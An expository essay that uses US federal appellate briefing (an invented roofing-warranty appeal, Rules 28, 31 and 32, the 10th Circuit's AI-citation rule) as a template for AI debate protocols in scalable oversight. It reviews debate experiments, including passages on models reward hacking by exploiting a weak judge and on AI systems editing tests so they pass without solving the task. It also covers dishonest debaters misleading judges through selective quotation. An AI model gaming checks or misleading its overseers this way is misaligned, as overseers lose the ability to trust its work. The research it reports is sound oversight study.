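# Appellate briefing as a template for AI debate protocols

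## How an appeal is briefed and how an AI debate is run

In appellate briefing, the parties to an appeal exchange written arguments addressed to a higher court. In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposing positions, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides between them. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods by which people or weaker AI systems supervise more capable ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while working at OpenAI.

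The judge in an appeal and the judge in an AI debate both have to choose between two sides that want to win. The appellate judge did not sit through the trial, and the debate judge did not write the program or work out the proof in dispute, and perhaps could not have. US federal courts have had a single national set of rules for appellate briefing since 1968. Those rules settle matters that designers of debate protocols are still experimenting with, such as how much each side may write and whether the side that opened gets another turn. Some of them may also work for AI debate.

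Irving and colleagues compared AI debate to legal argument, in which domain experts explain details to judges and juries who have no domain knowledge. They thought that a better understanding of when such arguments lead to the truth would help in designing debates. Their description fits a trial better than an appeal, but an appeal looks more like the debates that researchers run, since no witnesses appear and the decision-maker works from a short series of written turns.

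### A federal appeal from judgment to decision

The Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure govern briefing in the federal courts of appeals, which sit between the trial courts and the Supreme Court. The December 2025 amendments changed Rule 6 (bankruptcy appeals) and Rule 39 (costs) but not the rules on briefs, according to the current rules page on the federal judiciary's website (U.S. Courts). The Supreme Court (2026) ordered only one amendment to these rules to take effect on 1 December 2026. It changes Form 4, on which a party who cannot afford the filing fee reports their finances.

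An invented case will show the steps. Harlow owns two warehouses and hired Brent, a roofing company from another state, to re-roof both. The contract is 600 pages long, including schedules and amendments. When the south roof leaked, Harlow asked Brent to repair it under the warranty, and Brent refused. Harlow sued in a federal district court, which is a trial court. Without a trial, the judge ruled that clause 14 of the contract excludes damage from standing water and decided the case for Brent.

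Harlow has 30 days to file a notice of appeal. Harlow then becomes the appellant, the party who challenges the lower court's decision, and Brent becomes the appellee, who defends it. The court of appeals works from the record, which consists of the papers and exhibits that the parties filed in the district court, any transcript of the proceedings there, and a certified copy of the docket entries. All 600 pages of the contract are in the record because Harlow filed them as an exhibit. Neither side may normally add anything to the record, even if Harlow now finds a helpful email.

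Rule 31 sets the timetable for the briefs. According to the Second Circuit's *FRAP 31. Serving and Filing Briefs*, the appellant has 40 days after the record is filed to serve and file the opening brief, and the appellee has 30 days after service of that brief to respond. The appellant may reply within 21 days after service of the response, but must file the reply at least seven days before any oral argument unless the court allows a later date for good cause. If both sides use all their time, the written exchange takes 91 days. A court that routinely considers cases soon after the briefs are filed can shorten these periods.

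The consequences of not filing a brief differ for the two sides. If the appellant files no brief, the appellee may ask the court to dismiss the appeal. An appellee who files none can't speak at oral argument without the court's permission. The appellee may still win, however, because the district court's judgment stands unless the panel finds a reason to disturb it.

Harlow's opening brief relies on Schedule F, at page 412 of the contract, which provides for ten years of leak repairs "notwithstanding clause 14". Brent responds that Schedule F is headed "North Building". Harlow replies that the third amendment, at page 530, extended every schedule to both buildings. Harlow had put both documents before the district judge, who thought neither overrode clause 14. A panel of three judges then decides by majority. It may hear the lawyers in person or decide from the papers, and it can affirm the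 judgment, reverse it, or set it aside and send the case back to the district court.

### What goes into a brief, and how much

Rule 28 prescribes the contents of the opening brief and their order. The brief begins with a disclosure statement, in which a corporation names any parent company, followed by a table of contents and a table of authorities. The table of authorities lists the cases, statutes and rules that the brief cites for its legal claims, with the pages on which each appears. In the jurisdictional statement, the appellant explains why the district court had power to hear the case and the court of appeals has power to hear the appeal. The appellant then states the issues for review and gives a concise account of the facts and procedural history, with references to the record.

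A summary comes before the argument. In the argument, the appellant must give its contentions and the reasons for them, and cite the authorities and parts of the record it relies on. So to argue that Schedule F covers the south roof, Harlow must cite the place in the record where Schedule F appears and some legal authority for letting a schedule prevail over a numbered clause. For each issue, the appellant must also state the standard of review, which is how much weight the appellate court gives the decision under appeal. The appellant then states the exact relief it wants in a short conclusion, followed by a certificate of compliance with the length limit if Rule 32 requires one.

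The appellee's brief follows much the same plan, but Brent may omit the statements of jurisdiction, issues, facts and standard of review if it is satisfied with Harlow's, so that the panel doesn't have to read the same background twice. A reply brief needs only its argument and the two tables. The parties may not file further briefs without the court's permission.

Rule 32 limits a principal brief (the opening brief or the response) to 30 pages, or to 13,000 words if the filer certifies the count. The limit for a reply is 15 pages or 6,500 words. Tables and certificates do not count towards these limits. Harlow can therefore write up to 19,500 words across its opening brief and reply, and Brent can write up to 13,000 in its response.

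### How an AI debate runs

In the original version of debate, two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Irving and colleagues suggested, as a sample instruction to the judge, that the winner is the debater "who said the most useful true thing". The method's usefulness depends on their claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They wrote that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical matter.

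Now suppose that no court has ruled on the leaking roof, and a claims manager at Harlow's insurer has an hour to decide whether the warranty obliges Brent to repair it. One AI system, which has processed all 600 pages, answers yes and quotes Schedule F. A second answers no and quotes the heading "North Building". The first replies by quoting the third amendment. The manager decides from those three passages, without reading the rest of the contract.

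When a source is too long to show the judge, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it as they go, provided they cannot falsify what they reveal. In the roof debate, the software would have to guarantee that every quotation matches the contract word for word, so that a debater could not make up a fourth amendment.

"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment in which two AI players saw an image of a handwritten digit that the judge did not see. Each player named a digit, one truthfully and the other falsely, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge was a small image classifier, trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few pixels. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players picked the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar did not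 have to commit to one false digit at the start, the honest player's share of wins in the six-pixel game fell to 74.4%. These results are thin evidence about debates in words, where a debater can say false things as well as choose what to show.

In the original scheme, no debater has to argue for a position it thinks is false, and both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues named this as a difference from legal argument, where Brent's lawyer must argue for Brent whatever the lawyer thinks of page 530. Experimenters often depart from the scheme by assigning one side the false answer, as Irving and colleagues did in their digit experiment, to see whether the honest side wins.

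Several recent protocols give the two systems unequal roles. A proposer gives and defends an answer, and a critic assesses or attacks it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a Proposer and a Responder alternate arguments, and a human judge then rules on whether the transcript proves the proposed answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write the turns before judgment as A for an answer alone, AB for an answer and a critique, and ABA for an answer, a critique and a rebuttal. An appeal with a reply brief follows the ABA pattern. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with the proposer if it finds the answer correct, so both can win or both can lose.

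Researchers measure what an opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer unopposed. In some experiments the consultant must defend an answer the experimenters chose, which may be wrong. Elasky and colleagues point out that this makes consultancy look artificially weak, so they used "open consultancy", where the consultant argues for the answer it produced itself. On programming and logic problems, the consultant's argument still made judges more likely to accept its answer, whether or not it was correct. Adding a critic cut the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in three of five pairings of debater and judge models. In the other two, debate gave no benefit over consultancy.

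An appeal in which the appellee files no brief is close to consultancy. But the panel can still check the appellant's account against the district court's ruling and the record, while the judge in a consultancy may have only what the consultant says.

### Helping a judge and training a debater

The claims manager uses debate to improve one decision. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tests this use by comparing judges' accuracy before and after a debate, and the title gives the main result. Results differed between AI judges. In one analysis, accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% with GPT-5.2 as judge and fell from 85.26% to 78.95% with Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall was just short of conventional statistical significance.

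The other use is in training, and it is the one Irving and colleagues mainly had in mind. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good outputs, which requires somebody or something to recognise a good output. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives an example of this going wrong. When the training set-up for software tasks has even slight faults, AI systems often edit the tests so that they always pass, and leave the problem unsolved. When systems outperform people, a human reader may be unable to tell good work from bad. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the proposed remedy. Two systems debate during training, a human judges, and the verdict determines the reward, in the hope that honesty is the winning strategy. The debate can be dropped after training, so the claims manager would put a question to the trained system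 and get an answer without a second system arguing against it.

Kenton and colleagues tested a version of this on competition-style mathematics problems. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both the proposer and the critic. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept unchanged. It voted eight times on each exchange, and each side's reward was its share of the votes. In the A protocol, the proposer's reward kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problems, a failure known as reward hacking. In the AB protocol, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, a modest gain over the 72.6% reached without a critic, and a model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy did not fall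 after its peak, because on tasks with no answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

A well-designed debate game also doesn't guarantee a well-trained player. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* formalizes this point. The proposer may have a winning strategy exactly when its answer is correct, yet training may still fail to find that strategy. Lawyers are already trained when they reach the court of appeals, so the rules of briefing can more or less depend on their competence.

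Debaters in training may also get far fewer words than lawyers. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for any excess, but left the proposer's solution uncapped. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, since the judge tended to favour length. Word limits stopped this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a critic with 150 words sometimes cannot explain a real flaw clearly enough. Rule 32 presumably exists largely to save judges' reading time. The debate limit kept the critic from fooling the judge, so it need not be similar to a court's.

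### The parts side by side

The table pairs the parts of an appeal with those of a proposer–critic debate according to their place in the sequence.

| Appeal | AI debate | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Opening brief | Proposal | The brief attacks a decision that a court has already made. The proposal offers a new answer. |
| Response brief | Critique | The appellee defends the decision under appeal. The critic tests the proposal and, in some protocols, may agree with it. |
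| Reply brief | Rebuttal | The appellant chooses whether to reply. In a debate, the designer decides whether the protocol has a rebuttal. |
| Record | Source text | Appellate judges can open the whole record. A debate judge may see only the parts that the debaters reveal, or may see everything and lack the skill to assess it. |
| Panel of three | Judge | The panel decides by majority. A debate may have one human judge, or one model that votes several times. |

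The parts of an appeal and a debate can be matched by function as well as by turn order. Matched by function, the appellant corresponds to the critic, because both look for faults in someone else's answer, and the appellee corresponds to the proposer. The district judge's ruling then corresponds to the proposal, and the opening brief to the first critique. Which pairing is right depends on the rule under discussion, since turn order matters for a rule about who has the last word and function matters for a rule about who must persuade whom.

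### Error and truth

The largest difference is that an appellate panel decides whether the lower court erred, while a debate judge decides which answer is true. In a debate between a proposer and a critic, the judge decides whether the proposed answer is true.

In the roof case as told so far, the two are nearly the same. A panel usually considers the meaning of a written contract afresh, so if Schedule F covers the south roof, the district judge erred. The two would differ if there had been a trial in which Harlow's engineer blamed a defective membrane, Brent's engineer blamed drains that Harlow had let clog, and the district judge believed Brent's engineer. A panel overturns such a finding only if it is clearly wrong, so three judges could each think the membrane somewhat more likely to be the cause and still affirm. A debate judge with the same view of the evidence would have to decide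 that the membrane was the cause.

The panel may also find that the district judge made a mistake, such as admitting a document that should have been excluded, but still affirm because the mistake did not affect the outcome. Or it can send the case back without deciding who is right. The basic debate game has no way to send a question back. The closest equivalent is Irving and colleagues' suggestion that judges should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified.

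Despite these differences, both procedures can separate a result from the reasoning behind it. Courts of appeals review judgments, and they can affirm a correct result that the district court reached for a bad reason. Kenton and colleagues likewise had their judge rule on the proposer's final answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

The difference in purpose limits what debate researchers can learn from the courts' experience. A researcher can run a debate protocol on problems with known answers and count how often the judge gets them right, as Kenton and colleagues did with mathematics and Elasky and colleagues did with programs and puzzles. Appeals can't be checked this way. When the Supreme Court reverses a court of appeals, it shows that the higher court disagreed, not necessarily that the lower court was wrong. Some features of briefing also serve ends other than accuracy, such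 as ending litigation or respecting the trial judge who saw the witnesses. A briefing rule's survival for decades is therefore decent evidence that lawyers and judges can work with it, but much weaker evidence that it helps anyone find out what is true.

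## How appellate courts check what a brief says

Some briefing rules bear directly on accuracy because they let a reader trace a statement in a brief to a source outside it. The panel in the roof case, for example, can check what Schedule F provides instead of taking Harlow's or Brent's word for it.

### From a sentence to a page

Suppose Harlow's opening brief states that Schedule F promises ten years of leak repairs. Harlow's lawyer must follow the sentence with a page reference, usually to the appendix. The appellant files the appendix, a selection from the record that includes the main docket entries, the ruling under appeal and any other parts that either side wants the judges to see. If page 412 of the contract is page 87 of the appendix, the brief cites "App. 87". If Harlow left out the page with the "North Building" heading, Brent could have it included. The judges can also read parts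 of the record that neither side put in the appendix, and some courts use the original record instead of an appendix.

If the parties dispute whether the district court should have admitted a piece of evidence, *Rule 28. Briefs* (CustomsMobile) requires a brief that refers to it to cite the pages where a party identified and offered it and where the judge received or rejected it. The appellate panel can then see what the judge decided and usually what the other side said about the evidence at the time.

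Legal claims need references to authorities. For example, in *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited "Sawyers v. Norton, 962 F.3d 1270, 1286 (10th Cir. 2020)". That case begins on page 1270 of volume 962 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, and the relevant passage is on page 1286. The brackets give the court and the year. Anyone with access to a law library or legal database can find the page and check whether it supports the point.

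If the panel has to study the wording of a statute or regulation, the party must set out the relevant parts in the brief or in an addendum, or supply them as a pamphlet. A party who cites a federal decision that is not in a public database must file a copy of it. If a party finds an important case after the briefs are filed, it may send the court a letter of up to 350 words citing the case and explaining why it matters. The other side may respond within the same limit.

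### Facts from outside the record

The helpful email that Harlow found too late stays out of the appeal for two main reasons. The panel is deciding whether the district judge erred, and a judge can't err by ignoring an email that nobody filed. Brent has also had no chance to question the person who wrote it, and a court of appeals is poorly equipped to hear witnesses. If the email was an exhibit accidentally left out when the record was put together, the courts can restore it. If Harlow could not have found it earlier with reasonable diligence, the usual remedy is a motion asking the district court to reopen the judgment, which Harlow must make within a year.

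Judicial notice is a narrow exception. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 201, a court may accept a fact without evidence if it can't reasonably be disputed, because it is generally known in the area or can be readily confirmed from a source of unquestioned accuracy. If Brent argued that Harlow reported the leak a day late, and the contract counted business days, the panel could take notice that one of the days Brent counted was a federal holiday, but not that Harlow had let the drains clog. A party who objects is entitled to be heard.

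Both sides argue from the record, a fixed set of documents, and the panel can check any factual claim against it. However, the panel may describe the record perfectly and still be wrong about what happened if, for example, a decisive email was never in it. Judges are not limited in this way on questions of law, and may rely on cases that neither side cited.

### Who opens the sources

Brent's lawyers are usually the first to check Harlow's references. They know the record from the district court, they have 30 days to respond, and a false page reference is easy to use against Harlow. If Harlow's brief quoted Schedule F and omitted its heading, Brent's response would quote the heading and cite the page.

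The briefs then go to the judges and their law clerks, most of whom are recent law graduates working for one judge for a year or two. Practice varies by judge, but commonly a clerk reads the briefs, the cited pages of the record and the main cases, then writes a memorandum on how well these sources support each side's account. The judge reads the briefs and as much of the underlying material as seems necessary. After a judge drafts an opinion, a clerk usually checks its citations, and the other two judges can object to anything they think is wrong.

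### What deters a misstatement

Courts do not have time to check every reference in every brief with equal care, so they also depend on lawyers having good reasons to be accurate. Under the duty of candour in the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and must correct any false statement of material fact or law that the lawyer made earlier. The states have adopted versions of this rule that bind the lawyers they license.

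The lawyer must also disclose any decision from the controlling jurisdiction that the lawyer knows is directly adverse to the client and that the other side has not cited. Suppose the highest court of the state whose law governs the roofing contract has held that schedules prevail over numbered clauses. If Harlow does not cite that case and Brent's lawyer knows of it, Brent's lawyer must tell the panel about it, and can then argue that it does not apply.

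Lawyers have no matching duty to volunteer unhelpful facts. If Harlow's lawyer had overlooked the third amendment at page 530, Brent's lawyer could have kept quiet about it, but could not have told the panel that it didn't exist. The system relies on the opponent to find such facts.

A court that catches a misstatement can fine the lawyer, strike part of the brief, make the lawyer pay the other side's costs or, in a bad case, dismiss the appeal. It can also suspend the lawyer from practising before it, or put the lawyer's livelihood at risk by referring the matter to the state licensing authority.

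Reputation matters too, since many appellate lawyers appear before the same judges for years. A judge who finds that a lawyer overstated one case is likely to read that lawyer's next brief with suspicion, even if it is for a different client. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (AFP, 2026) quotes Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks AI errors in court cases, as saying that after such an error the lawyer's credibility "is in tatters". But he also says that some of these lawyers still win, because they were right on the merits. A court can punish the lawyer and still rule for the client, so the penalty for a false citation need not distort the result.

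### Invented cases and invented witnesses

A lawyer once had to invent a case deliberately, but a language model can do it by accident, making up the parties, the volume and page numbers, and a plausible quotation. These errors, known as hallucinations, also occur in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, although newer ones may do better.

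On 10 July 2026, two courts ruled on fabrications that the opposing side had caught. In the Eleventh Circuit, a former employee of the Florida Department of Corrections was appealing over his demotion and dismissal. His reply brief cited two nonexistent opinions and at least five invented quotations from the court's own decisions. An appellee has no right to answer a reply brief, so the department filed a motion asking the court to strike those passages. According to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026), the employee's lawyer withdrew the passages, called the request moot and never explained how they had got into the brief. The court struck the passages, awarded the department its legal fees for the sanctions work and referred the lawyer to its conduct committee. It also upheld the judgment for the department because it found nothing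 in the record linking the employee's treatment to his discrimination complaint.

The other ruling, which Eugene Volokh excerpted for Reason, was the California Court of Appeal's in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*. Del Biaggio's lawyer had used AI to add material to the opening brief during recesses in another trial. He intended his paralegal to verify the quotations, but she believed he had already done so. The court held that the plan would have been improper even if she had checked them, because a lawyer has to read the authorities the brief cites. It added that the quotations should have made him suspicious. They stated exactly the proposition he needed, and one was attributed to a California Supreme Court opinion from 26 years earlier, yet he had not found them when he researched the same issue for the trial court.

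The lawyer withdrew the false statements only a few days before oral argument, more than three months after the Bansens' motion had alerted him. The court fined him $1,500, payable to the court, and awarded nothing to the Bansens, although they had first pointed out some of the errors. Courts therefore do not always compensate the opponent who does the checking.

Judges and their staff also find fabrications. In *Moore*, a woman representing herself appealed the dismissal of her employment claims. The Tenth Circuit could not find eleven of her cited cases on Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and two others did not support the points she cited them for. The court affirmed the dismissal and, in the alternative, dismissed the appeal as a sanction for her misuse of AI.

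Two months later the same court decided an appeal by Kusmin Amarsingh, a lawyer representing herself in a discrimination case against Frontier Airlines. The panel could not find seven of the cases she cited, and Colorado Politics (2026) reports that it also noted a quotation that did not exist. The Tenth Circuit again affirmed the district court's decision. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports that the court fined her $1,000 and sent its ruling to the disciplinary authorities in Maryland, where she is licensed.

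In a murder appeal in New Mexico, the defence brief named witnesses who did not exist. To catch that error, someone has to check the trial record and find that no such people testified, because looking up case names would not expose it. The lawyer admitted using a brief with AI-generated errors, and the state's Supreme Court fined him $5,000, according to Law360's *New Mexico Atty Hit With $5K Fine For Bot-Tainted Brief*.

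In the most troubling of these cases, *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a wife asked a Georgia trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband should not have been allowed to notify her of the case by publishing a notice. Her husband's lawyer cited fictitious cases in opposing the request. The court refused to reopen the divorce, and its order included two of the fictitious citations (Freed, 2025, *Georgia court confronts lawyers' apparent use of AI*).

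Trial judges often ask the winning side to draft an order for them to sign, which is one way a lawyer's citations can end up in a ruling. In one case, a problem with the citations in such an order came to light on appeal. The Court of Appeals of Georgia set the order aside, sent the case back for a new hearing and imposed a penalty for a frivolous motion.

### The Tenth Circuit's certification rule

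On 20 November 2026 the Tenth Circuit adopted a rule on AI-assisted filings, effective 1 January 2027. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that lawyers and people representing themselves will have to certify that a human has verified the cited authorities and quotations. *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (РАПСИ, 2026), from a Russian legal news agency, gives the fullest press account, drawing on court documents and Reuters. According to this article, the filer must confirm that each authority exists, that the quotations and references are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments. The record must also support the filer's factual claims. The rule does not forbid the use of AI.

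The court can act on its own initiative or at an opponent's request, and can penalise the lawyer, the client or both. It may refuse to consider the affected argument, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or affirm the decision. It may also impose a fine, begin disciplinary proceedings or order payment of the other side's costs. Dismissing the appeal or affirming the decision can only penalise an appellant. If Brent cited invented cases in defence of the district court's judgment, either of these would let Brent win, so the court would have to strike Brent's brief or use one of the other penalties.

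Reuters described the Tenth Circuit as the first federal court of appeals to adopt such a rule, but other courts had already acted on the problem. In September 2025, the Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel warned in *In re*, a general order on the use of AI in court submissions, that AI platforms lacked the accuracy legal writing requires. *Standing Order 26-01* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas makes litigants responsible for verifying AI-assisted content, including citations, paraphrases, and factual background. Florida now requires anyone who signs a court filing to verify that its authorities exist and are accurately cited.

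The Fifth Circuit considered a similar rule but dropped it in 2024, after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* makes the same argument against requiring lawyers to label AI-assisted filings. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it after reasonable inquiry. A court had already used that rule to punish the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, who did not read and verify their AI-generated filing. However, Rule 11 governs district courts, so a court of appeals has to rely on its own rules and powers.

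According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), the Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, accepted that lawyers already had to check their filings but said the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings from people who had not checked them.

Requiring lawyers to certify that citations were checked adds something to the duty of candour. Model Rule 3.3 forbids statements that the lawyer knows to be false, but a lawyer who never looked up a case may not know that it is invented. A lawyer who certifies a check that never took place has made a false statement about their own conduct, which is much easier to prove. However, a certificate does not guarantee that anyone checked. The lawyer in *Del Biaggio* already had a protocol that called for human verification, and might well have signed a certificate sincerely believing that his paralegal had followed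 it.

### How many cases there are

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed or that no court discussed, so the true number of fabrications must be higher.

The database held 129 cases in mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) records 1,545 cases as of 4 June 2026. The legal software company Vaquill reports 2,184 as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The increase from June to October implies about five new entries a day.

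Even so, according to Henderson, Charlotin has found that cases of invented citations fell worldwide in 2026, which he attributes to greater awareness and better language models. His database can keep growing while false citations decline, because its total is cumulative, a ruling may come months after the filing it concerns, and he adds older decisions as he finds them. Its growth is therefore poor evidence of how many false citations lawyers are filing now.

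### Where the checks fail

This checking depends on sources that exist outside the argument. Westlaw held the same cases whatever Moore wrote in her brief, so a search could show that eleven of the cases she cited were missing. *Shahid* is worrying because a lawyer who finds a fictitious case in a court's order has some reason to trust it.

Checking also takes time. Suppose Harlow's and Brent's main briefs cite 80 authorities between them, and a clerk needs ten minutes to find and read the relevant passage of each. That comes to more than 13 hours for one appeal, not counting time spent on the record.

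Trial courts can face similar pressure. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma found fabricated cases, wrong citations and misstatements of law across eleven filings by the plaintiffs' lawyers, including a motion for sanctions. The court wrote that the filings "were trusted, but never verified".

Invented cases are the easiest misstatements to catch, because a search will usually expose them within minutes. To find that a real case does not support a claim, someone has to read and understand it, so courts probably miss many more misdescribed cases than invented ones. Eleven of the thirteen bad citations in *Moore* were to cases that did not exist, but that does not show that invention is more common than misdescription.

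The judge's training matters most here. Appellate judges and their clerks have spent years learning to read cases and statutes, so they can tell when a lawyer has stretched one. They have no such advantage with technical evidence. In the version of the roof case that went to trial, the panel could confirm from the transcript that Harlow's engineer blamed the membrane, as Harlow's brief stated, but not whether the engineer was right. Appellate judges can partly avoid that question by deferring to the district judge who heard both engineers, but a debate judge may have to answer it with no earlier decision to defer to.

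## Debate judges who cannot check what they are told

The panel in the roof case can read and understand page 412 of the contract. It can also read the engineers' evidence, but may not be able to assess it.

A judge may be unable to verify a claim because they lack access (they can't see the source) or competence (they can see it but can't tell whether it supports the claim). Appellate judges normally have both on the questions they decide for themselves, but a debate judge may lack one or both.

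Lack of access and lack of expertise need different remedies. The insurer's claims manager, with an hour to deal with 600 pages, mainly lacks access, and a free week would fix that. But if the dispute depended on a hydraulic model of the roof drains and the manager had never studied hydraulics, even the complete file and a free month might not help.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

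Experimenters can easily create a lack of access by hiding a text from the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science-fiction stories about 27,700 characters long, with hard comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset. The judge saw a question and two possible answers, one of them right. Two people who had the whole story each defended an assigned answer. Because the plots were invented, general knowledge was almost no help to the judge.

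Most of the debaters came from New York University's debating team. In each turn they could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted these quotations in yellow so the judge knew they were verbatim. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single person defended an answer that was wrong half the time. The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

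Judges also stated how confident they were, and their score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability they gave the right answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who gives each answer a probability of 50% and stops immediately scores −1. The average score was −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies, so by this measure the average judge would have done better to answer 50% immediately than to listen to a consultant.

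Debate gave no such advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, which is not a meaningful difference. GPT-4 quoted much less than the humans did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, which made its consultancies easier to judge.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Their debates lasted three rounds, with 150 words for each argument. AI judges reached 76% accuracy with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help, while human judges reached 88%, 78% and 60%.

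To get stronger debaters, Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 16 versions of an argument. A second model, which like the judge had not seen the story, picked the version most likely to persuade the judge. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because the selection helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

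These are among the best results that debate has produced, but the problem they address often has a simpler solution. An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 76% through debate. Giving the judge the source, as appellate courts do with the record, is better when the judge is competent and has time to read it. Debate is more useful when the source is too long for the judge to read, or when reading it would not help.

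### What a verified quotation guarantees

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debaters marked their quotations, and a tool labelled each one as verified if it exactly matched text in the story and as unverified otherwise. The experimenters told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

The label guarantees that the quoted words appear in the source in that order. In the roof debate, neither side could add a "not" when quoting clause 14. The tool instantly checks every quotation against the source, as a law clerk would by looking up the page, and this requires no judgment. It would presumably have caught the invented quotations in *Del Biaggio* before anyone filed the brief.

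However, the tool doesn't check the text around the matching words. Suppose the contract says "Brent does not promise that it will repair leaks caused by standing water". A debater could quote "it will repair leaks caused by standing water" and get the verified label. The tool would also verify the promise in Schedule F if the debater left out the heading "North Building". It can't determine whether a genuine sentence about gutters is relevant to who must repair the roof, and it doesn't label fair paraphrases as verified.

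Exact matching also can't reveal what nobody quoted. If neither debater mentions the third amendment, every quotation can be genuine and the manager can still get the answer wrong. Protection against omission comes from the opponent, as it largely does in court. Michael and colleagues reviewed the judges' mistakes and found that in 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence to the judge.

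The opponent still has to find and use the evidence. In 46% of debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater did not present something important when it was needed. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument the honest debater had made. The amount of verified text seems to matter less than who selects it. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two human debaters combined (402 characters against 362), but their judges still did worse.

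An appellate judge who suspects that a quotation is misleading can read the page before it, but a judge in these experiments could at most ask the debaters for more material, and the debaters decided what to send.

### When nothing is hidden

Michael and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only the expertise that comes from having read a text. They did not know whether the result would hold when debaters were better at reasoning than the judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object more strongly in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, arguing that hiding information is a poor substitute for a real gap in ability because a well-informed judge can still fall for a lie too sophisticated to follow.

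In two experiments from 2022 that Michael and colleagues discuss, judges could skim the story for 90 seconds and then read one or two turns of argument. Debate did not significantly improve their accuracy. Michael and colleagues suggest that the judges may have learned more from skimming than from the debaters and so given the arguments little attention.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, was the main test of debate with nothing hidden from the judge. It extended debate to mathematics, programming, logic and questions that combine text with images. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy in this test than in the hidden-text experiments. According to Jiang and colleagues, debate could do worse than asking the judge to answer the question directly.

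Debate also did poorly with weak judges in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. On expert-level questions, judges of standard debates were right 49.2% of the time. This is about as good as a coin toss, because in the situation they study, two models disagree and one of them has the right answer. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the models worked together to find the source of their disagreement and could change their answers. However, they assume that the models are broadly honest, and say that a dishonest model would be a similar threat to both methods.

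Hiding the text from the judge therefore makes debate look more effective than it otherwise would. A debater can help a judge who can't see the story simply by quoting the decisive sentence. But when the judge already has the whole answer, the critic has to point out a fault in it, and the judge has to recognise it as one.

### Five strong debaters and five weaker judges

Elasky and colleagues studied this second situation in the experiment cited earlier for its effect on wrong answers. They used 976 competitive programming problems, for which a program is correct if it passes a set of hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

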